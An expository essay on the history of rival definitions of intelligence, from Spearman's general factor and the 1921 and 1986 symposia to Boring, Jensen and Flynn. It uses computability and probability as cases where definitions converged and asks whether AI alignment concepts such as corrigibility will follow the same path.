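# The many definitions of intelligence, and whether alignment concepts will repeat their history

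## How to tell whether rival definitions are making progress

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is the mental ability behind understanding, learning and solving problems. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have tried for more than a century to define it more exactly, but they have not agreed on a definition. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions, and new ones still appear. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) examined six leading definitions, found fault with all of them and proposed another. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

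AI alignment has a similar but more recent history. Alignment broadly means making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, though researchers dispute the exact meaning. They have proposed definitions of optimization, goal-directedness (how far a system's pursuit of a goal explains its behaviour), corrigibility (a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown) and alignment itself, often hoping that better concepts would make the subject easier to think about. Some of them call this work deconfusion.

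The number of definitions a field has proposed does not show whether it is making progress, so alignment researchers cannot use it to judge whether they are repeating the history of intelligence. New definitions may keep appearing without replacing the earlier ones, refuting them or proving equivalent to them, a pattern called "definitional churn" here. Or the rivals may converge, because someone proves them equivalent, people split them into separately named concepts, or people drop all but one. The two patterns can look the same for years, since both produce a steady run of papers proposing new definitions.

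### Informal, operational and formal definitions

An informal definition uses ordinary words. The Cambridge Dictionary's entry for intelligence, which Chen quotes, begins with "the ability to understand and learn well". Anyone can follow it, but "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence", and learning well may mean different things for a child and a computer program.

An operational definition defines a quantity by the procedure used to measure it. A familiar example is "Intelligence is what IQ tests test." Two examiners who give the same test can compare results without agreeing on anything about the mind. But nobody who accepts the definition can ask whether the test measures intelligence well, because whatever it measures is intelligence by definition.

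A formal definition is a mathematical statement from which people can derive consequences. Formal definitions of intelligence usually need some terms from machine learning. An agent is a system that chooses actions, and an environment receives those actions and returns observations and rewards, which are numbers that score how well the agent is doing. A researcher could define one agent as more intelligent than another if it collects more reward, on average, over a stated set of environments. Given the set and the method of averaging, ranking two agents is in principle a calculation. Most of the argument is then about which environments to include and how much each should count.

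### Carnap's account of replacing a vague concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how an exact concept replaces a vague one, a process he called "explication". He thought we should ask whether one replacement is more satisfactory than another, not whether it is right or wrong, because the old concept is too inexact to fix a single correct answer. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he listed four requirements that a replacement should meet.

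Carnap set four requirements for a concept that replaces an older one. It should be similar to the old concept, so that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed large departures. For example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales, and zoologists found it more useful to exclude them. The new concept should also be exact, with rules of use clear enough to connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can state many general laws or theorems with it. Finally, it should be simple, but simplicity matters only once the other three requirements are met.

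Each requirement is a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses, and a concept can come to meet the requirements better over time. For temperature, people first had the word "warm", then the comparison "warmer than", then a numerical scale. A definition can also meet some requirements very well and still be useless. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. That definition is exact and simple, and anyone with a stopwatch can apply it, but it has nothing to do with what people meant by the word.

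Two objections to Carnap's method matter for intelligence. Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected that replacing a concept only serves to "change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once they are restated exactly. That answer will not satisfy everyone who asks whether a machine is intelligent and gets a number. The philosophers Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. A replacement that stays very close to the old concept tends to teach people little that is new, so scientifically useful replacements tend to move away from it.

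Two researchers who weigh Carnap's four requirements differently can therefore each keep defending a favourite definition without making a mistake. Chen applied all four requirements to intelligence, following a similar exercise by Pei Wang in 2019, and produced one more definition. Carnap's list is a good guide for designing a concept, but it helps less in judging whether a whole field is making progress. For that, it helps to look at two fields that did make progress.

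### Computability

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide, for any formula in a basic system of logic, whether the formula is provable. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution. Proving that no such method exists would require an exact definition of a method. Logicians had a rough idea of one as a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow to an answer in finitely many steps, without insight or ingenuity, but the terms "insight" and "ingenuity" were vague.

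One early candidate for a definition of calculability was the class of primitive recursive functions, which a person can calculate by a restricted kind of step-by-step recursion. For a while it seemed possible that these were all the calculable functions there are. Then Ackermann described a function outside the class that a person can calculate by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) dates the class to 1923 and the counterexample to 1928.

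Alonzo Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, then proposed a definition to match what he called a "somewhat vague intuitive notion". He gave it in two forms. In one, a function is calculable if a person can obtain its values by repeated substitution in a notation called the lambda calculus. In the other, it is calculable if its values follow from a finite set of equations, which makes it "recursive" in a broader sense than the one that had failed. Stephen Kleene did most of the work of proving that the two forms pick out the same functions.

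In England, Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, had started from an imaginary machine that has a finite number of internal conditions and reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. He learned of Church's proposal while preparing the paper and outlined a proof in an appendix that the two definitions are equivalent. Turing (1937), in *Computability and λ-definability*, gave the full proof. It showed that his machines can compute every function definable in the lambda calculus, and that every function they can compute is recursive. Logicians had already proved that every recursive function is definable in the lambda calculus. Together, these three results show that the three classes are identical. Other people later tried quite different starting points, and every exact characterization so far has given the same class.

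This is about as good as convergence gets, but the equivalence proofs did not persuade everybody that the definition was right. Emil Post, who had independently reached an analysis close to Turing's, complained that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which hid "the need of its continual verification". Georg Kreisel later asked what rules out a systematic error, since equivalent definitions can all be wrong together. Kurt Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted the definition only when he saw Turing's analysis, which started from what a human clerk does. A clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many squares of paper at a glance, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing argued that a machine can reproduce any calculation within those limits. His argument supported what Carnap later called similarity,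 the match between a definition and the informal concept, which equivalence proofs cannot establish.

The definition also affected people who had no interest in definitions. Church and Turing each used his own version to prove that the method Hilbert and Ackermann wanted cannot exist, and Hilbert and Ackermann removed the sentence expressing hope for one from the 1938 edition of their book.

Computability may be an unusually favorable case, though. Gödel remarked in 1946 that logicians had defined notions such as provability only relative to a particular formal language, and that computability was the first interesting notion of its kind whose definition didn't depend on the language chosen. A similar result for intelligence or alignment would be rare.

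### Probability

The debate over probability made progress in another way, by separating two concepts. By the 1940s scholars had several definitions of probability, and each camp spent much of its effort criticizing the others. Carnap asked what each camp was trying to define and found two answers. One was degree of confirmation, or how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The other was long-run relative frequency, or how often a kind of event occurs in a long series of trials. A historian who says that a document is probably a forgery is talking about support from evidence, while an insurer who says that one house in a thousand burns down each year is talking about frequency. Carnap held that no broader concept covers both, and he named them probability₁ and probability₂.

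Each side in the dispute over probability could keep its definition and give up only the claim that it was the word's sole meaning. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, wrote that Carnap "did well to distinguish two concepts of probability" and that science needs measures of both reasonable belief and objective chance.

The arguments continued within each half. Carnap at first hoped to find a single correct measure of confirmation, but later worked with ever larger families of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) now counts, with some hesitation, three main concepts: support from evidence, a person's degree of confidence, and physical chance. It reports ongoing disputes about each. The parties mostly share a set of rules that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Probabilities are never negative, the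 whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible events add up. People who disagree about what a probability is can therefore usually agree on how to calculate with one. But some leading interpretations break Kolmogorov's rule for infinite sums, and the rules don't single out probabilities, since suitably scaled lengths and masses obey them all too.

### Four checks

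The two histories suggest four questions to put to any group of rival definitions.

1. Can anyone prove that two of the definitions are equivalent, or produce a case on which they disagree? Turing did the former for his definition and Church's, and Ackermann's function did the latter for an earlier candidate. If the definitions are too loose for either, argument alone is unlikely to end the dispute.
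2. Do later definitions retire earlier ones? It is not enough for the author of a new definition to criticize the old ones. Other people have to stop using an old definition for the purpose in question, or keep it under a narrower name, as logicians did with the primitive recursive functions.
3. Do different people who apply the definition to the same thing get the same measurement? The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked something close to this of any account of probability: there must be some method, at least in principle, for finding out what the probabilities are.
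4. Does any claim or decision outside the debate depend on the definition? The way to find out is to swap in a rival and see whether a theorem, an experiment, an engineering choice or a law would change. Church and Turing could not have stated their impossibility result without an exact definition of a method. If nothing changes, the definition is idle, however elegant it is.

A definition can pass one check and still be bad. The 100-metre sprint easily passes the third check, and equivalent definitions pass the first even if they all share Kreisel's systematic error. Judging a definition also takes time, because we can see whether a concept is fruitful in Carnap's sense only as other work comes to rely on it. Turing's machines came thirteen years after the primitive recursive functions, and for most of that period an observer running these checks would have seen a failed candidate and no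 replacement.

### When many definitions do no harm

Several definitions of one word may also be harmless, because people use the word for several purposes. Carnap's method allows a different explication of the same concept for each. Computer scientists use "complexity" for the time or memory an algorithm needs and also, as Chen points out, for the number of layers in a neural network, and nobody needs to choose between these meanings.

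Harm comes when someone carries a conclusion from one sense of a term to another without noticing. Carnap's work on confirmation contains a clear case. Scientists who say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H may mean that H is now likely, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. Or they may mean that E has made H more likely than before, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease in the second sense, but the patient still probably doesn't have it.

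Evidence can "confirm" a hypothesis in the sense of raising its probability or in the sense of making it likely, and mixing the two senses leads to a paradox. Two rules both sound right. If a hypothesis implies the evidence, the evidence confirms the hypothesis. If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms whatever the hypothesis implies. Suppose E and X are any two unrelated statements. "E and X" implies E, so by the first rule E confirms "E and X". But "E and X" also implies X, so by the second rule E confirms X, which means every statement confirms every other. Carl Hempel published a paradox of this type in 1945. The first rule holds for raising a probability, apart from extreme cases, and the second holds for being likely. Neither holds in general for the other sense. Carnap drew this distinction, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he admitted in his second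 edition that he had failed to keep the two senses apart in parts of the first.

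## Psychologists measure intelligence before agreeing what it is, 1904–1923

Psychologists began measuring intelligence before they had defined it and hoped to learn from the measurements what it was, whereas Church and Turing settled on exact definitions before proving their theorems. Within twenty years the psychologists had tested millions of people and still had no agreed definition.

### Spearman's general factor

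The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, deliberately began without a definition. He took four things that people might reasonably call intelligence and estimated each separately: a pupil's place in school examinations, that place adjusted for age, the impression the pupil made on teachers, and common sense outside school. To estimate common sense, he asked the oldest child in a village school to name the sharpest of her schoolmates, then the sharpest of those left, and so on. The second-oldest child gave her own ranking. Spearman also measured how finely pupils could distinguish musical tones, shades and weights, because earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such sensory tests were related to intelligence.

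He then calculated correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that they put people in the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that knowing a person's place on one doesn't help predict their place on the other. Spearman compared 22 boys at a preparatory school on Classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and musical talent. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.83 between Classics and French to 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music. Psychologists now use the name "positive manifold" for the finding that scores on different mental tests almost all correlate positively. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) calls it the empirical core of intelligence research.

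Positive correlations alone do not imply a single general ability, and Spearman had two further arguments that there was one. The first corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. In the village school, the sensory tests correlated with the ratings of intelligence at 0.38 on average. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25. Spearman divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 and got about 1. He concluded that what the ratings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common.

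To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have. The shooting is good evidence for the formula, but the result about intelligence still came from only 24 children. If the sensory tests had correlated with one another at 0.40 in another village, the same calculation would have given about 0.8.

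Spearman's other argument came from the order of the correlations. At the preparatory school, Classics correlated most strongly with the other subjects, followed by French, English and mathematics. Pitch discrimination and musical talent each correlated with these four subjects in almost the same order. Spearman thought this pattern was too regular to be chance. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each subject draws to some degree on this function and otherwise on something specific to itself. He left the nature of the function for later research. Psychologists came to call it the general factor, or g.

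### What one factor predicts

A small example shows why a single factor would produce such an order. Suppose the score on each of four tests is the sum of two parts, one that depends on a common factor and one that is specific to the test. The specific parts are unrelated to the factor and to one another. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Let the loadings be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings.

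| | Test B (0.8) | Test C (0.7) | Test D (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (0.9) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test B (0.8) | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test C (0.7) | | | 0.42 |

The numbers fall along every row and down every column, as they nearly did in Spearman's data. There is also a more exact pattern. Four tests can form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same answer each time:

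- A with B, and C with D: 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- A with C, and B with D: 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- A with D, and B with C: 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The products are equal because each multiplies the same four loadings. A researcher can't observe the loadings directly, but can check whether the products match using the six correlations. Spearman later made this his standard test for a general factor. Tredoux (2025) explains in *A Gaggle of g's* that Spearman calculated the differences between such products throughout a table of correlations and looked for values near zero.

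The test can fail if two of the measures share something beyond the common factor. If A and B were both vocabulary tests, for example, their correlation might be 0.85 instead of 0.72. The product for that pairing would then rise to 0.357 while the other two stayed at 0.3024. Spearman's own four school subjects give products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

### Thomson's dice

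Equal products do not prove that there is one common factor, although one common factor would make them equal. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this with dice in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916). He used ten imaginary tests and 145 dice, each standing for some influence on performance. A boy's score on a test was the total of the dice Thomson had assigned to it. Of the dice, 109 counted toward only one test each. The other 36 each counted toward several tests, but never more than five, so none resembled a general factor.

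In this set-up, two tests correlate because they share dice. One of Thomson's tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives an expected correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or about 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and applied the criterion Spearman then used, on which a perfect one-factor pattern should score 1. Their totals scored 1.04, although only four pairs of columns were reliable enough to include under Spearman's rules. The expected correlations differed from those of a real one-factor arrangement by an average of only 0.016, and Thomson estimated that a researcher would have to test more than a thousand people to tell the two apart.

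Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the result in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but argued that Spearman's criterion would accept it, and many others like it, as proof of a general factor. He called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

Scores on different mental tests correlate, so the tests must draw on some of the same abilities or on abilities that are connected in some other way. A single cause common to every test is only one possible explanation. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, still found a modern version of Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. Other psychologists have proposed that abilities such as memory and language strengthen one another as a child develops.

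### The 1921 symposium

Meanwhile the practical use of tests had grown enormously. The French psychologist Alfred Binet had turned them into something teachers could use, and the US Army had tested nearly two million men, as Spearman (1927) recounts in *The Abilities of Man*. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they took intelligence to be and how group tests could best measure it. It also asked them what the most crucial next steps in research were. Fourteen replied, including several who had built widely used tests, and the journal printed their replies as *Intelligence and Its Measurement*.

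Edward Thorndike, of Teachers College at Columbia University, doubted that sharp definitions were worth much effort. He thought people sorting human behavior into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in about ninety percent of cases, but seldom on exact boundaries. For example, he thought even a scholar's achievements might depend partly on eye muscles that make reading a pleasure. He considered definitions "pragmatic", and on that understanding he defined intellect as the ability to give responses that are good "from the point of view of truth or fact".

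Thorndike also thought that intellect was specialized, so the best of a thousand children at mental multiplication would not be the best at verbal puzzles. A test score was therefore valuable for what it could predict. A good set of tests would predict a 12-year-old boy's book learning rather accurately, his thinking about machines or crops less accurately, and his dealings with people perhaps less accurately still. Thorndike admitted that he and his colleagues had sometimes claimed more than this.

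Lewis Terman of Stanford University equated intelligence with abstract thinking. He rejected a popular definition by the German psychologist William Stern, who had called intelligence general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. Following Stern's countryman Ernst Meumann, Terman objected that the definition gives no way to judge the value of different kinds of adaptation. He wanted psychologists to first find out what demands people make on intelligence, then analyze the mental functions that meet those demands. He wrote that people of very low ability can see, hear, balance a bicycle or steer a car about as well as a genius, so the important differences had to lie elsewhere, for example in the ability to extract meaning.

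Stephen Colvin of Brown University also criticized Stern's definition, but for being too narrow. He thought intelligence was mental adaptability to the environment, whether or not a situation posed a new problem. Taken literally, this would include the instincts of ants and wasps, so he restricted it to adjustments that an individual has learned or can learn, which in effect made intelligence the capacity to learn. Colvin argued that test makers already accepted this in practice, because a vocabulary test takes little ingenuity and can reveal intelligence only by showing how much a person has learned. Such a test is therefore valid only if everyone taking it has had the same chance to learn.

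Louis Thurstone of the Carnegie Institute of Technology defined intelligence as the capacity to hold back an instinctive response while it is still forming, and to change it in light of imagined alternatives. He doubted that anyone had ever measured intelligence as such, and he saw no practical need to. A school or an employer needs a test that predicts success at a particular task, and such a test may work better if it also picks up persistence or temperament. But he complained that the literature on mental tests so far contained "no science, no principles, no psychology".

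Encyclopedia.com's entry *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing* treats the answers of 1921 as largely supplementary, with each writer stressing a different aspect of the same behavior. That is fair for a typical schoolchild, whom most of the fourteen would probably have rated much alike. It is less convincing for an animal that learns to get through a maze by trial and error. The animal is showing intelligence on Colvin's definition, which he counted as a merit, but if intelligence is abstract thinking, as Terman held, it is showing little or none.

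The respondents also disagreed about which abilities to include. Melvin Haggerty, another of the fourteen, counted sensation and perception as parts of intelligence. Terman denied that important intellectual differences would be found in those abilities. Spearman, however, had reported in 1904 that the ability to tell two tones apart depended almost entirely on general intelligence.

So researchers could find cases where the definitions conflicted, but nobody gave up a definition because of them. Spearman noted that almost all the opinions of 1921 differed widely and that the contributors had not even tried to reconcile them. A second symposium, in 1986, produced the same kind of disagreement. Spearman also objected that defining intelligence in terms of adaptation or learning explains what it is for but not which mental operations it involves.

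The lack of an agreed definition affected the tests. According to Spearman, authorities were about evenly split on whether memory was part of intelligence. Binet's tests included memorizing, while the US Army's left it out. Terman included it in his tests for individuals but not in his tests for groups. If his definition of intelligence had guided the choice, he would probably have treated memorizing the same way in both.

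### Can measurement come first?

In 1916, Terman had defended measuring intelligence before defining it. He pointed out that physicists measured electricity accurately while they were still badly wrong about its nature, so it was unreasonable to demand a complete definition of intelligence before measuring it. Spearman accepted only part of the comparison. A physicist can do without a theory of electricity but needs to know which of several galvanometers is connected to the circuit. Similarly, a psychologist can leave the nature of intelligence open but has to decide whether a memory test measures it.

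In his 1921 reply, Terman warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a particular scale. No existing scale covered every kind of material at every level, he wrote, so researchers should not judge a new test only by its agreement with old ones. They also needed outside evidence, but they had to choose it sensibly. For example, a low correlation with success as a streetcar driver would be no reason to condemn an intelligence test.

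Two years later, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote what Terman seems to have been warning against: "Intelligence is what the tests test." The sentence appeared in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), a *New Republic* article for readers alarmed by the Army results. Army psychologists had found that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, meaning that adults did about as well on the tests as average fourteen-year-olds. Boring thought readers were alarmed because they misunderstood what the tests measured.

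Boring observed that people differ greatly in how well they do on a test and cannot change their scores much by trying harder. He also observed that a different test gives roughly the same differences between them, and that children improve until they are about fourteen on average, while mostly keeping their rank among children of their age. From this he concluded only that intelligence "as a measurable capacity" has to be defined "at the start" as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He called this definition narrow, but the only "point of departure" for a rigorous discussion until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

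Correlation studies were to supply the extension. Researchers could compare any measurable ability with test scores across many people and learn how far it depended on intelligence. Boring suggested that an ability with a correlation of 60 percent is roughly 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent some special ability. Under Spearman's 1904 rule, which squares the correlation, intelligence would account for only 36 percent. Psychologists had already found that the separate parts of a test, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, correlate less well with one another than one complete test does with another. Boring's explanation was that each part measures both intelligence and a special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total.

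Boring wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical term than "intelligence", since the word's ordinary meaning is much broader than anything the tests measured, but he said "the damage is done". He was as unhappy with "mental age" and "mental growth", because they suggest that the whole mind stops developing at fourteen, when skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and Boring saw no reason to doubt the surgeons' value to the army.

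### Is Boring's definition circular?

Critics usually call the definition circular, because it defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and an intelligence test is a test that measures intelligence. According to Van der Maas and colleagues, psychology students learn early on that the definition is silly.

The charge fails because Boring was pointing at existing tests, such as the Army's, which anyone could identify by name without already knowing what intelligence is. He also had a rule for admitting new tests. He wrote that mazes and puzzle boxes for animals measure a special ability along with the common factor, and that psychologists cannot treat them as tests of intelligence until correlations establish a connection. Colvin's definition counts the animal in the maze as intelligent, but Boring considered that an open empirical question.

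Boring's definition still allows substantive claims about intelligence. He ended with a list of claims that psychologists could make about intelligence as he defined it, including that it develops mostly in childhood, changes little or not at all in adult life, and is largely settled by the age of five. These claims do not follow from the definition, and any of them could turn out to be false. He told readers to wait for more research on heredity.

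One better objection is that the starting set of tests has no justification beyond the fact that psychologists had built them. Test makers, as Spearman pointed out, had often selected items for their agreement with teachers' opinions. A definition that starts from the tests therefore also starts from whatever the teachers had in mind. Correlating new measures with old ones cannot easily correct this. If all the existing tests leave out slow, careful reasoning, a new test of it will correlate poorly with them and look like a test of something else.

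Boring ran into this problem himself. Critics complained that the tests put too much weight on speed, and both Colvin and Thurstone had said in 1921 that time limits were unfair to careful thinkers. Boring replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. On that view, slow and accurate people have less of it, and if they do their work more smoothly, that is a special ability and "not intelligence as the tests test it". This part of his argument comes close to being circular, because he defended the tests' emphasis on speed with a picture of intelligence drawn from tests that rewarded speed.

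Boring also did not keep to his own definition. By the middle of the article he was saying that no test measures pure intelligence, and that every test measures special abilities too. If so, intelligence is only part of what the tests test, namely the common factor behind the scores. That was Spearman's theory, and Thomson had used dice seven years earlier to show that the correlations could not establish it. Van der Maas and colleagues defend Boring's definition more literally than he did. They argue that if no single cause lies behind the scores, an IQ is an index like the Dow Jones average, and "intelligence" can mean only what the tests measure.

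## A second symposium finds the disagreement unchanged in kind, 1986–2016

In 1986, sixty-five years after the *Journal of Educational Psychology* sent out its questions, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked a new group of experts what intelligence is. They published 24 answers in the book *What Is Intelligence?* The study of the mind had changed a great deal since 1921, and many of the contributors did not work on intelligence tests, but as a group they agreed no more than the original fourteen had.

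### Twenty-four new definitions

Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, recount that some contributors approached intelligence through biology, stressing differences between species or the role of the central nervous system. Others wrote mainly about mental processes, or about motivation and goals. Anne Anastasi, an authority on psychological testing, treated intelligence as a quality of behavior rather than of a person. Others held that the demands and values of an environment determine which behavior is intelligent there. The book included a framework of 55 categories, or combinations of categories, for sorting the 24 definitions, some of which fell under more than one.

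Sternberg and Cynthia Berg compared the attributes that experts had named in 1921 and in 1986. According to Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human Abilities* (1998), the abilities to learn and to adapt to the environment remained important, while metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself, received new emphasis. Metacognition was a new name for an old idea, which Sternberg and Kaufman trace to Aristotle. Binet had also counted evaluating and controlling one's own behavior as part of intelligent thought.

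Listing attributes this way can make experts look more united than they are. For example, a tally would count both Stern and Colvin under "adaptation", even though Colvin objected to Stern's definition.

Urbina and Dillon find the 1986 definitions considerably more sophisticated than those of 1921, and suggest that experts' views may have grown further apart. The two symposia are weak evidence of growing disagreement, because the 1986 editors drew on a wider range of specialists. The 1921 answers might have been just as varied if the journal had also asked biologists and anthropologists.

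Several contributors in 1986 stressed culture. *Intelligence and Creativity* quotes Anastasi's definition of intelligence as a combination of the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. By that definition, the content of intelligence will differ from place to place, and people's ideas of intelligence certainly differ. Sternberg and Kaufman report that Chewa adults in Zambia include cooperativeness and obedience in intelligence, and that the word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships. A survey in Taiwan found five components in people's idea of intelligence, including one that closely resembled g and another that consisted of knowing when not to show one's intelligence.

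Such surveys describe everyday concepts, and a scientific concept can differ from those, as the zoologists' concept of "fish" did. Some of the variation may also come from translation, because a researcher has to decide whether a word in another language matches "wise", "smart", "clever" or "cunning".

Even so, a community's idea of intelligence may have practical effects. In San Jose, California, researchers asked parents from several ethnic groups and their children's teachers what makes a child intelligent. Latino parents tended to emphasize social competence, while the teachers put more weight on cognitive skills. The more closely a group's parents agreed with the teachers, the better its children did at school, without exception. Sternberg and Kaufman conclude that teachers reward children who have learned the teachers' idea of intelligence. But parents who think like teachers may also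 resemble them in language or education, which could help their children too.

Psychologists already had a way to separate some of these meanings. In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb distinguished "Intelligence A", a person's innate potential, from "Intelligence B", the way the brain works after it has developed. Psychologists call what the tests measure "Intelligence C". Boring's definition fits Intelligence C, and Colvin's capacity to learn is closer to B. A similar split helped with probability, and some theorists still use Hebb's terms. But most of the disagreement in 1921 and 1986 was about what belongs in Intelligence B, which the new terms could not settle.

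### Jensen's case for dropping the word

Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the 1986 book the following year and asked where the field's cumulative gains were. By 1994 he had decided that the problem was the concept of intelligence itself. His *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence* compared it with two ideas that scientists had abandoned.

Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance which they believed escaped from burning materials. Some materials gained weight when they burned, so defenders of the theory had to suppose that phlogiston had negative weight. Nobody could measure it, and chemists gave it up once they understood burning as rapid oxidation. The physician Anton Mesmer claimed that a force called animal magnetism flowed from a hypnotist's mind into the subject's. Investigators found no sign of the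 force apart from the trances Mesmer had used it to explain, and the term became another word for hypnosis.

Jensen thought intelligence was in much the same position after nearly a century of failed attempts to define it. He called Boring's definition "patently vacuous". He wanted psychologists to drop both the word and the concept from science and not look for a synonym. He thought phrases such as "practical intelligence" and the plural "intelligences" only made the confusion worse.

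Jensen proposed to start from abilities instead. He defined an ability as something a person can do voluntarily and with some consistency, and that observers can score against an objective standard such as accuracy or time. Parallel parking and spelling a word are both abilities. An ability is mental if differences in eyesight, hearing, strength or dexterity account for almost none of the differences in how well people perform it. Understanding a question is a mental ability, because a blind person who hears the question can understand it as well as a sighted person who reads it.

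Single abilities of this kind correlate only weakly with one another. Jensen put the average correlation between two randomly chosen test items at about 0.10, and found that it seldom exceeds 0.20 even in tests built to be uniform. A long test can still be very reliable, because what the items share adds up while their differences tend to cancel out. By the standard formula, a hundred items with an average correlation of 0.20 give a test a reliability of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Jensen gives 0.99). Scores on different tests also correlate, and researchers can extract g from those correlations. Jensen thought this was all a science of mental ability needed, and that nobody had to define intelligence.

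Jensen's procedure settles some old arguments. Haggerty and Terman disagreed in 1921 about whether perception belongs to intelligence, whereas Jensen could measure how much of the variation in a perceptual task comes from sharp eyes or ears. But he still chose what to study. Judges who agree on whether a sum is correct may disagree on whether a remark was tactful or a poem original, and if they do, his definition doesn't count tact and originality as abilities. Someone who considers them part of intelligence will say that Jensen left part of it out, as critics said of Boring.

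The comparison with phlogiston also has a weakness. Chemists abandoned phlogiston when they had a better explanation of fire. Jensen offered g, but g is a statistical summary of test scores, and he himself said that explaining it was still a major task.

### Flynn's reply to Jensen

In *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), Haier, Flynn and Sternberg each answered that question separately, and James Flynn used his answer to argue that Jensen had been mistaken. Flynn was known for showing that intelligence test scores had risen enormously over the twentieth century. He agreed that scientific theories need measurable concepts, but thought we also need a general concept of intelligence to put the tests in context. His definition starts from the mental problems that people in a particular time and place most want solved. Given an equal opportunity, the more intelligent person learns to solve those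 problems better or faster.

Flynn gave the example of Dutch scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. If the 1982 average is set at 100, the 1952 average was 80. Flynn thought scores had risen because Dutch society had come to put a higher priority on the kind of logic the test requires, which people learn at school. He did not believe that the typical Dutchman of 1952 was close to having an intellectual disability.

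Jensen knew about the rising scores and compared test scores to shadows used to measure people's height. If we measure everyone's shadow at the same time and place, the shadows rank people correctly. If we measure some people at noon and others in the evening, we can't tell who is taller unless we know how to correct for the time. Jensen wanted the equivalent of a ruler, and hoped to get one from reaction times and brain measurements.

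With such a ruler, Jensen could have checked whether the Dutch had changed in some basic capacity or had only become more familiar with problems like Raven's. Flynn would not have accepted the result as a comparison of intelligence, because on his definition the two generations faced different priorities, and he thought no test could correct for that kind of cultural difference. Both men accepted that the scores had risen, but better data would not have ended their disagreement.

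### The statements of 1994 and 1996

Jensen's proposal came out the same year as *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that started a bitter public argument about intelligence and American society. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted a statement of what she considered mainstream science on the subject and invited 131 researchers to sign it. Fifty-two signed, including Detterman and Jensen.

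The statement describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. By this definition, intelligence is broader than book learning or test-taking skill, and includes "catching on" and working out what to do.

This description could attract many signatures because it includes so much. It covers both Terman's abstract thinking and Colvin's learning, and the phrase "among other things" lets a psychologist add musical ability without contradicting it. It also gives no way to compare a person who learns quickly with one who plans well. Jensen could sign it without giving up his proposal, since he expected "intelligence" to survive in everyday speech and objected only to its use in science.

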